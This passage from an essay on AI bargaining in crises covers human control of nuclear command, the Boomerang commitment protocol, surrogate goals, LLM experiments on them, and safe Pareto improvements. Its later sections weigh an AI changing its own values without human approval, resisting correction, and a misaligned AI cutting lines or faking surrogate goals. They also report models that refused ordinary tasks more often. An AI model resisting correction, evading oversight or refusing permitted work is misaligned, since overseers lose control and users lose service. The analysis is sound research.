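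Talks with Russia have produced less. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to human control at a summit in Shenzhen that November. In the declaration they issued, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but don't mention AI. They give no date for the dialogue, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Pravda.Ru also reported that no nuclear-armed state supported a 2025 United Nations resolution calling for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems.

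Governments that endorse human control may not mean the same thing by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states have no shared definition of the term. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards for human authority over a launch to be meaningful.

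Those safeguards would have to protect more than the final order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, people in nuclear command systems have also checked and analysed the information those systems provide, and dealt with technical faults as they arose.

Stopping an escalation takes time, and AI could reduce the time available. At a workshop reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025), presenters worried more about AI outputs designed to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people could check without time pressure. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI will speed up warfare, and that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-written lists of options that leave out more creative responses. A commander with only a few minutes to decide is unlikely to think of retreating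 if the list doesn't include it.

To stop an escalation, people also need information they can use. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure and opaque software can leave people with little influence over a decision even when they formally keep the authority to make it.

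AI might instead help. A president responding to a warning of nuclear attack may already have only a few minutes to decide. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that software that quickly estimated the damage from different options could let the president decide more carefully than is possible today. This seems plausible if the options include doing nothing, and if the software's errors are easier to spot than the president's would have been.

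Even with enough time and information, a person can do little to stop an escalation without the authority to refuse. If an officer's orders allow her only to confirm what the system recommends, she delays the action without exercising any judgement. The same is true if refusing would end her career and confirming wouldn't.

American law protects refusal to some extent. *Nuclear command and control*, a reference article, explains that the military's use of AI must not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. So if the people involved are dead, confused or unwilling, the decision is not carried out. In the river dispute, by contrast, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

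Human control over nuclear weapons does not guarantee an ability to back down. A president could have sole control over every warhead while an AI decided what to demand from a rival and when the ultimatum expired. By the time anyone asked the president to approve a launch, the easy ways to back down might be gone.

### What better design can fix

Some of these failures persist only because nobody has fixed them. Arden gains nothing from a minister who trusts her AI too much or whose briefings have distorted her judgement. It could require her approval for any demand backed by a serious threat, give her advice from a source independent of the AI, and have her write down before a crisis what she would be willing to lose. It could also test its AIs together. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding AIs for coordinating on waiting, which is feasible when one government runs them all. Boria might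 demand more if the minister backs down more reliably, but any willingness to retreat carries that risk, and it doesn't justify leaving her badly informed.

Other fixes have strategic drawbacks. Arden could adopt the American default, so that a threat lapses unless the minister renews it. The earthquake that killed the cabinet would then cancel the attack, but anyone could also cancel it by killing the minister or cutting the minister's telephone line at the right moment. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared an enemy that would try to win a nuclear war by killing its leaders first.

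Lack of time is hard for one side to fix alone. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too sharply. These work because a regulator can impose them on every trader at once. Nobody can impose a pause on both Arden and Boria, and if Arden alone waits ten minutes before responding, it may lose its pumps in the first four minutes. The two governments would have to agree on a delay, and each would need to be able to check that the other was observing it.

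An AI that can't prove its intentions is also easier to replace before a dispute than during one. Arden could have bought a system that Boria's engineers could inspect, but nobody was thinking about dams at the time. Once the crisis has begun, any replacement Arden offers will look like a trick to Boria.

Better engineering makes deliberate delegation more attractive because it makes the locks more reliable and easier to prove. The minister in that case has made no error that a designer could correct. She would keep her override only if she expected to lose less by keeping it, or if Boria gave up its own override-proof weapons at the same time. In a modest example of the latter, Biden and Xi's 2024 statement renounced the same kind of lock for both countries. Neither government can easily check that the other has kept its word, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the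 software that controls when it opens.

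## Can retreat stay possible without rewarding threats?

When Arden's minister backs down, she saves the pumps but rewards Boria for holding firm. A better arrangement would make a clash less harmful without changing how the water is divided. Giving Boria more water would reward threats, and Boria would have a reason to reject any arrangement that gave it less.

Three proposals come close to keeping retreat possible without rewarding threats. One delays when commitments become binding, another gives rivals something harmless to threaten, and the third replaces war with something less destructive when bargaining fails.

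### A steering wheel that comes back

In the usual story about Chicken, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and can't get it back. Under a proposal called the Boomerang protocol, the wheel returns once, and the driver chooses whether to catch it. AIs would register their commitments on a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or one run by a powerful international body. The system would record the time of each commitment and enforce three rules:

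1. A commitment binds only after a fixed tentative period. Until then, the AI that made it can withdraw it.
2. Before the period ends, the AI submits its final decision in scrambled form. It reveals the decision only afterwards.
3. An AI can make its decision depend on another AI's decision only if its own tentative period ends later.

In the proposal's example, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10 points. A driver who swerves loses 20, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. The tentative period lasts one minute, and the cars will meet after three minutes. After one second, Alice commits to daring. Bob hasn't seen this and commits to daring a second later, which would make a crash certain in the ordinary game.

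At 53 seconds, Bob submits a scrambled decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Two seconds later, Alice submits a scrambled decision to hold firm. Once both periods have ended, they reveal their decisions. Alice has held firm, so Bob withdraws. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20.

Because the scrambling hides Bob's decision from Alice, he can't use it to frighten her into withdrawing, and he gains nothing by daring regardless. If Alice withdraws, he gets 10 points either way. If she holds firm, he loses 20 points with the conditional decision instead of 100. To discourage leaks, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Alice still has to trust Bob to choose sensibly. With these payoffs, she should hold firm only if she thinks the chance that he will dare regardless is below 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent.

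A further rule leaves room for a better deal. At 37 seconds, Bob could propose that both cars stop and that he publicly declare Alice the braver driver and give her one point. Alice would get 11 and Bob −1. But Alice can also hold out for more by rejecting his offers, and she might reject the last one too late for him to make another.

Boomerang makes a clash much less harmful, but it decides who gets what by speed, so Alice wins because she was a second faster. In the river dispute, the AI that registered first would get its 60 per cent. It could have asked for 99, since its rival would still rather take 1 per cent than lose its pumps. The protocol confines the race to the beginning, which is better than a race that ends in ruin, but it also makes committing early safer and therefore more tempting.

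The protocol works only if AIs make their commitments inside it. If Bob can bind himself somewhere else and prove it, Alice has to swerve even though she was first. Nearly everyone would therefore have to use the protocol, perhaps with penalties for outside commitments, but each participant would prefer that others impose those penalties. A state that already expects to win such contests has little reason to join, so adoption might be easier before anyone knows who will have an advantage.

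Bob could also cheat through a proxy. He announces that he will dare regardless, then pays a reliable third party to scramble and submit that decision for him. Nobody else can show that they know what the proxy submitted, so nobody can cancel it, but Alice may well believe the announcement. Or Bob might dare from second place just to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making participants anonymous would prevent this, but it would also erase good reputations.

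The tentative period gives a human overseer a protected time to retreat. If it lasted a day, Arden's minister could discover the clash and withdraw her demand. Boria would gain little by counting on this, because a conditional decision already gives it 60 per cent whenever she withdraws, without risking the pumps. But after the deadline she can no longer withdraw, just as with any other lock.

### Something harmless to threaten

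A surrogate goal is a goal added to an AI to give threateners a harmless target in place of what its overseer values. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AIs, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year.

In Baumann's example, Alice changes her goals so that she cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay, the threatener makes a useless sphere and she stays alive.

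Suppose an attack on Arden's pumps would cost Boria $2 billion. Arden could build an AI that cares as much about stopping Boria from burning $2 billion of Boria's own money as it does about protecting the pumps. Either threat would then be equally likely to work. Boria still gets its water if the AI gives in, but if the AI refuses, Boria burns the money and Arden keeps its pumps.

Boria needs a reason to prefer the decoy. DiGiovanni suggests making it slightly cheaper to threaten. For example, Arden's AI might take a threat to burn $1.9 billion as seriously as a threat of a $2 billion attack. A larger discount could compensate a threatener who isn't sure the AI really cares about the decoy.

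The AI's responses to the two threats have to match closely. If it took the burning less seriously, Boria would go back to threatening the pumps. If it gave in to the burning more readily, Arden would lose more water and attract more threats. Baumann also warns against using the change to make threats less profitable. A rival that expected this might attack the real pumps to punish Arden for adopting the decoy.

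A surrogate goal therefore passes the test by design, but Arden still loses water to threats as often as before. It works well with the softer rule of refusing about one threat in 16. If carrying out a threat against the decoy harms Boria as much as attacking the pumps would, the refusals deter Boria equally well and the pumps stay intact.

The surrogate goal would stop working if a minister could overrule the AI. She would see Boria threatening to burn its own money and have no reason to give up any water to prevent it. If Boria expected her to refuse, it would threaten the pumps instead. So a surrogate goal works only if the people it protects let their AI make concessions that seem absurd to them.

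The AI might also want to drop the decoy, since caring about platinum spheres only attracts threats involving them. Or it might protect the decoy with a second decoy. Baumann suggests making the AI value keeping its new goals, though he admits that blocking every change could be a mistake if good reasons for one emerge later. Making the AI protect its goals would also make it less corrigible. One of his readers suggested choosing an event that sometimes happens anyway, so the AI would have a reason to keep caring about it.

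Matching the threats is harder when Boria knows things that Arden doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows what each threat would cost to carry out, for example in damage to its reputation. Suppose only Boria knows whether attacking the pumps would cost it $1 billion or $3 billion. A $1.9 billion decoy won't tempt it if the attack costs only $1 billion. If Arden makes the decoy cheap enough to deflect that threat too, Boria can threaten Arden for much less whenever the real attack would have cost $3 billion. Arden must choose between leaving some threats aimed at the pumps and encouraging more threats overall.

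### Tests with language models

The first experiments on surrogate goals appeared in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The researchers drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat and an equally costly decoy threat. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Its ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about him, and its decoy threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to the decoy threat exactly as often as it normally gives in to the ordinary one.

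The researchers compared a simple prompt, which explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one, with more elaborate methods. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples so that it would respond the same way to both kinds of threat. In another, they split the task into three separate queries. They used the first to check whether a text contained a decoy threat, the second to translate any decoy threat into the ordinary one, and the third to get a response using a prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. In a variant, they fine-tuned a model to do the translating.

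The separation matters because a model that recognises a decoy can also infer that refusing will do no real harm, which gives it the same incentive as the minister.

The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios to look for side effects. In these, money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. An AI with a well-behaved surrogate goal shouldn't campaign against such burning, for example when an artist burns banknotes.

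| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Change in behaviour when no threat was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model didn't reason first |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three separate queries | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. Fine-tuning and the three-query method had little or no effect on these scores. On balance the researchers favour the three-query method, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable for that model.

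The experiment's prompts partly shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer prompts to prevent both problems.

The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. A more serious limitation is that no threatener in the experiments chose between threatening the real target and threatening the decoy. The experiments show that a model can be made to treat the two threats similarly, but not that a rival would choose to threaten the decoy. The models could also only give in or refuse. Arden could respond to a real attack by repairing its pumps, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be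 if Boria burned a pile of money.

### Replacing the war

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Another kind keeps every demand and changes only what happens when the demands are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides about to fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war, so the stronger side would keep its advantage without a fight.

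AIs that can read each other's code could arrange this through renegotiation. Arden's program would work like this:

1. Read Boria's program. If it doesn't renegotiate, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies.
3. If the result would be a destructive clash, propose an outcome that both sides prefer to it.
4. If Boria's program proposes the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the original strategy.

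In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then switch to attempting a takeover without doomsday devices. They are still in conflict, but both prefer this to the doomsday device being triggered.

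DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a side can offer to renegotiate without weakening its position, as long as the other side doesn't treat it worse for having offered. Suppose Arden's program offers to renegotiate to a particular outcome. If Boria's program doesn't propose the same outcome, Arden's program does what it would have done anyway, so Arden loses nothing. If Boria's program does, Arden is better off.

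The two sides might still propose different replacements for the war, which would bring back the original problem. The paper therefore lets each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The main theorem states that, under certain assumptions, each side will want a program that guarantees it at least what it would get from the efficient deal that is worst for it. A deal is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. If neither country can demand more than 60 per cent of the river, each is guaranteed at least 40 points. If either can demand all of it, the guarantee falls to zero, which is still far better than −100.

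The assumptions are demanding. Both sides must choose their programs independently, read each other's code perfectly and know each other's payoffs. Each must also believe that its rival won't punish it for offering a fallback. That belief is somewhat reasonable, since Arden can withhold the fallback from a rival that bargains harder because of it. But Boria might not take that condition into account and could bargain harder with anyone who renegotiates.

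DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the published procedure offers the fallback too freely, so a rival has little to lose by bargaining harder over what replaces the war. He expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

Some agreements of this type may not need perfectly readable code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) constructs safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others need to be able to verify only afterward. Two states could check whether a promised payment arrived more easily than whether a piece of software would send it.

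### Cheaper clashes, bolder demands

A milder clash may encourage bolder demands, as the prospect of rescue by a minister may. The table shows how much this could matter in the original river game, in which each AI holds at 60 or settles for 40, by comparing three possible results of a clash. "Unchanged" means that the AIs hold as often as they would if a clash still destroyed the pumps, and "adjusted" means that they change how often they hold in response to the milder result.

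| Result of a clash | Demands | How often each AI holds | How often they clash | Average result for each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose their pumps (−100 each) | – | 1 time in 15 | 0.4% | 49.3 |
| No treaty (0 each) | Unchanged | 1 time in 15 | 0.4% | 49.8 |
| No treaty (0 each) | Adjusted | 1 time in 5 | 4% | 48.0 |
| Each takes 40 | Unchanged | 1 time in 15 | 0.4% | 50.0 |
| Each takes 40 | Adjusted | Always | 100% | 40.0 |

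If each side is guaranteed 40 points after a clash, holding never does worse than settling. Both AIs can then hold every time, which wastes a fifth of the river every year. By this measure, the countries did better when a clash could ruin them. But nobody loses any pumps, and someone who mainly wants to prevent threats from being carried out might gladly accept losing 9 points a year.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that would keep demands from rising. Under "participation independence", Arden's AI demands what it would have demanded if Boria had refused to renegotiate. Under "foreknowledge independence", it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that Boria would refuse. An AI that asks for 60 per cent whether or not Boria renegotiates meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50 had it known that Boria would refuse. DiGiovanni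 isn't sure which condition rivals would insist on. Under either one, Arden would have to prove what its AI would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid the problem by improving all the outcomes in proportion, including the peaceful ones. The players write their moves on paper in a "token game", having bound themselves to act on the result. In one example, each payoff *v* from a game of Chicken becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5:

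| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first player dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second player dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a move the second player would never choose alone, which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. The first player then passes some of the gain back. When both write "dare", they draw lots and actually crash only 5 times in 12. Because all the payoffs have shrunk and shifted together, neither player has more reason to dare than before. In the symmetric equilibrium of both games, each player dares one time in six.

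This passes the test better than the other designs, but it needs spare value to share out. The river has none because every settlement already uses all the water, so any change that gave one country more after a peaceful deal would give the other less. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can often get around this by selling an outside investor a contract whose payout depends on how the token game ends. That might suit two companies, but it is harder to see who would buy such a contract from two states close to war.

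Renegotiation and token games both require the minister to decide early. She can choose which outcomes would be acceptable substitutes for an attack and rule out any that harm civilians. But if Boria thinks she might still order the attack after Arden loses the lottery that replaced the war, it has no reason to accept the lottery. So she has to give up the power to fight after a loss, although she could safely keep the power to concede more than the result requires, as long as Boria didn't come to count on it.

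### When there is nobody left to ask

Developers could block these arrangements by accident while trying to keep humans in control. DiGiovanni imagines a company that guards against misalignment by strictly forbidding its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could not adopt one. Its rivals could still threaten whatever it had learned to care about, including by threatening to make any remaining minds suffer.

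DiGiovanni proposes an exception to the rule that would let the AI change its values without approval if the change is a surrogate goal and it is impossible to check with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems right if everyone is dead, since there would be no human control left to lose. The danger is that the AI would have to judge whether everyone is dead.

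If the earthquake that killed Arden's cabinet also cut every line to the capital, the AI might conclude that nobody was left to ask, even though a new government was forming two hundred kilometres away. Boria could also cut the lines deliberately, and a misaligned AI could cut them itself or not look very hard for survivors. If a real extinction had a one in 10,000 chance in a given year and a convincing false alarm had a one in 100 chance, the AI would face about a hundred false alarms for every real extinction.

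The AI would also have to judge what counts as a surrogate goal. A misaligned AI could use that label for any change it wanted, and an honest one could get the details wrong. Mistakes might be hard to undo, because rivals will threaten the surrogate goal instead only if they believe the AI will keep caring about it. People who restored contact after a false alarm could find that the AI had good strategic reasons to resist correction.

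The exception might also come too late. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and an AI that has just fought a war of extinction has probably already made several.

It would be safer for people to approve a surrogate goal while they are still around. Arden's government could specify the decoy, test it for side effects and build it into the AI from the start. Baumann suggests that building it in early would also make it easier for rivals to believe in. If the government preferred to keep the decoy dormant, the AI would decide only when to switch it on, not what to value. The government could require evidence from several independent channels over many months before the decoy switches on, and have it switch off if an overseer returned. But somebody first has to work out how to build a decoy that rivals will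 aim at, and the Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that safe Pareto improvements receive only about two and a half people's worth of full-time work.
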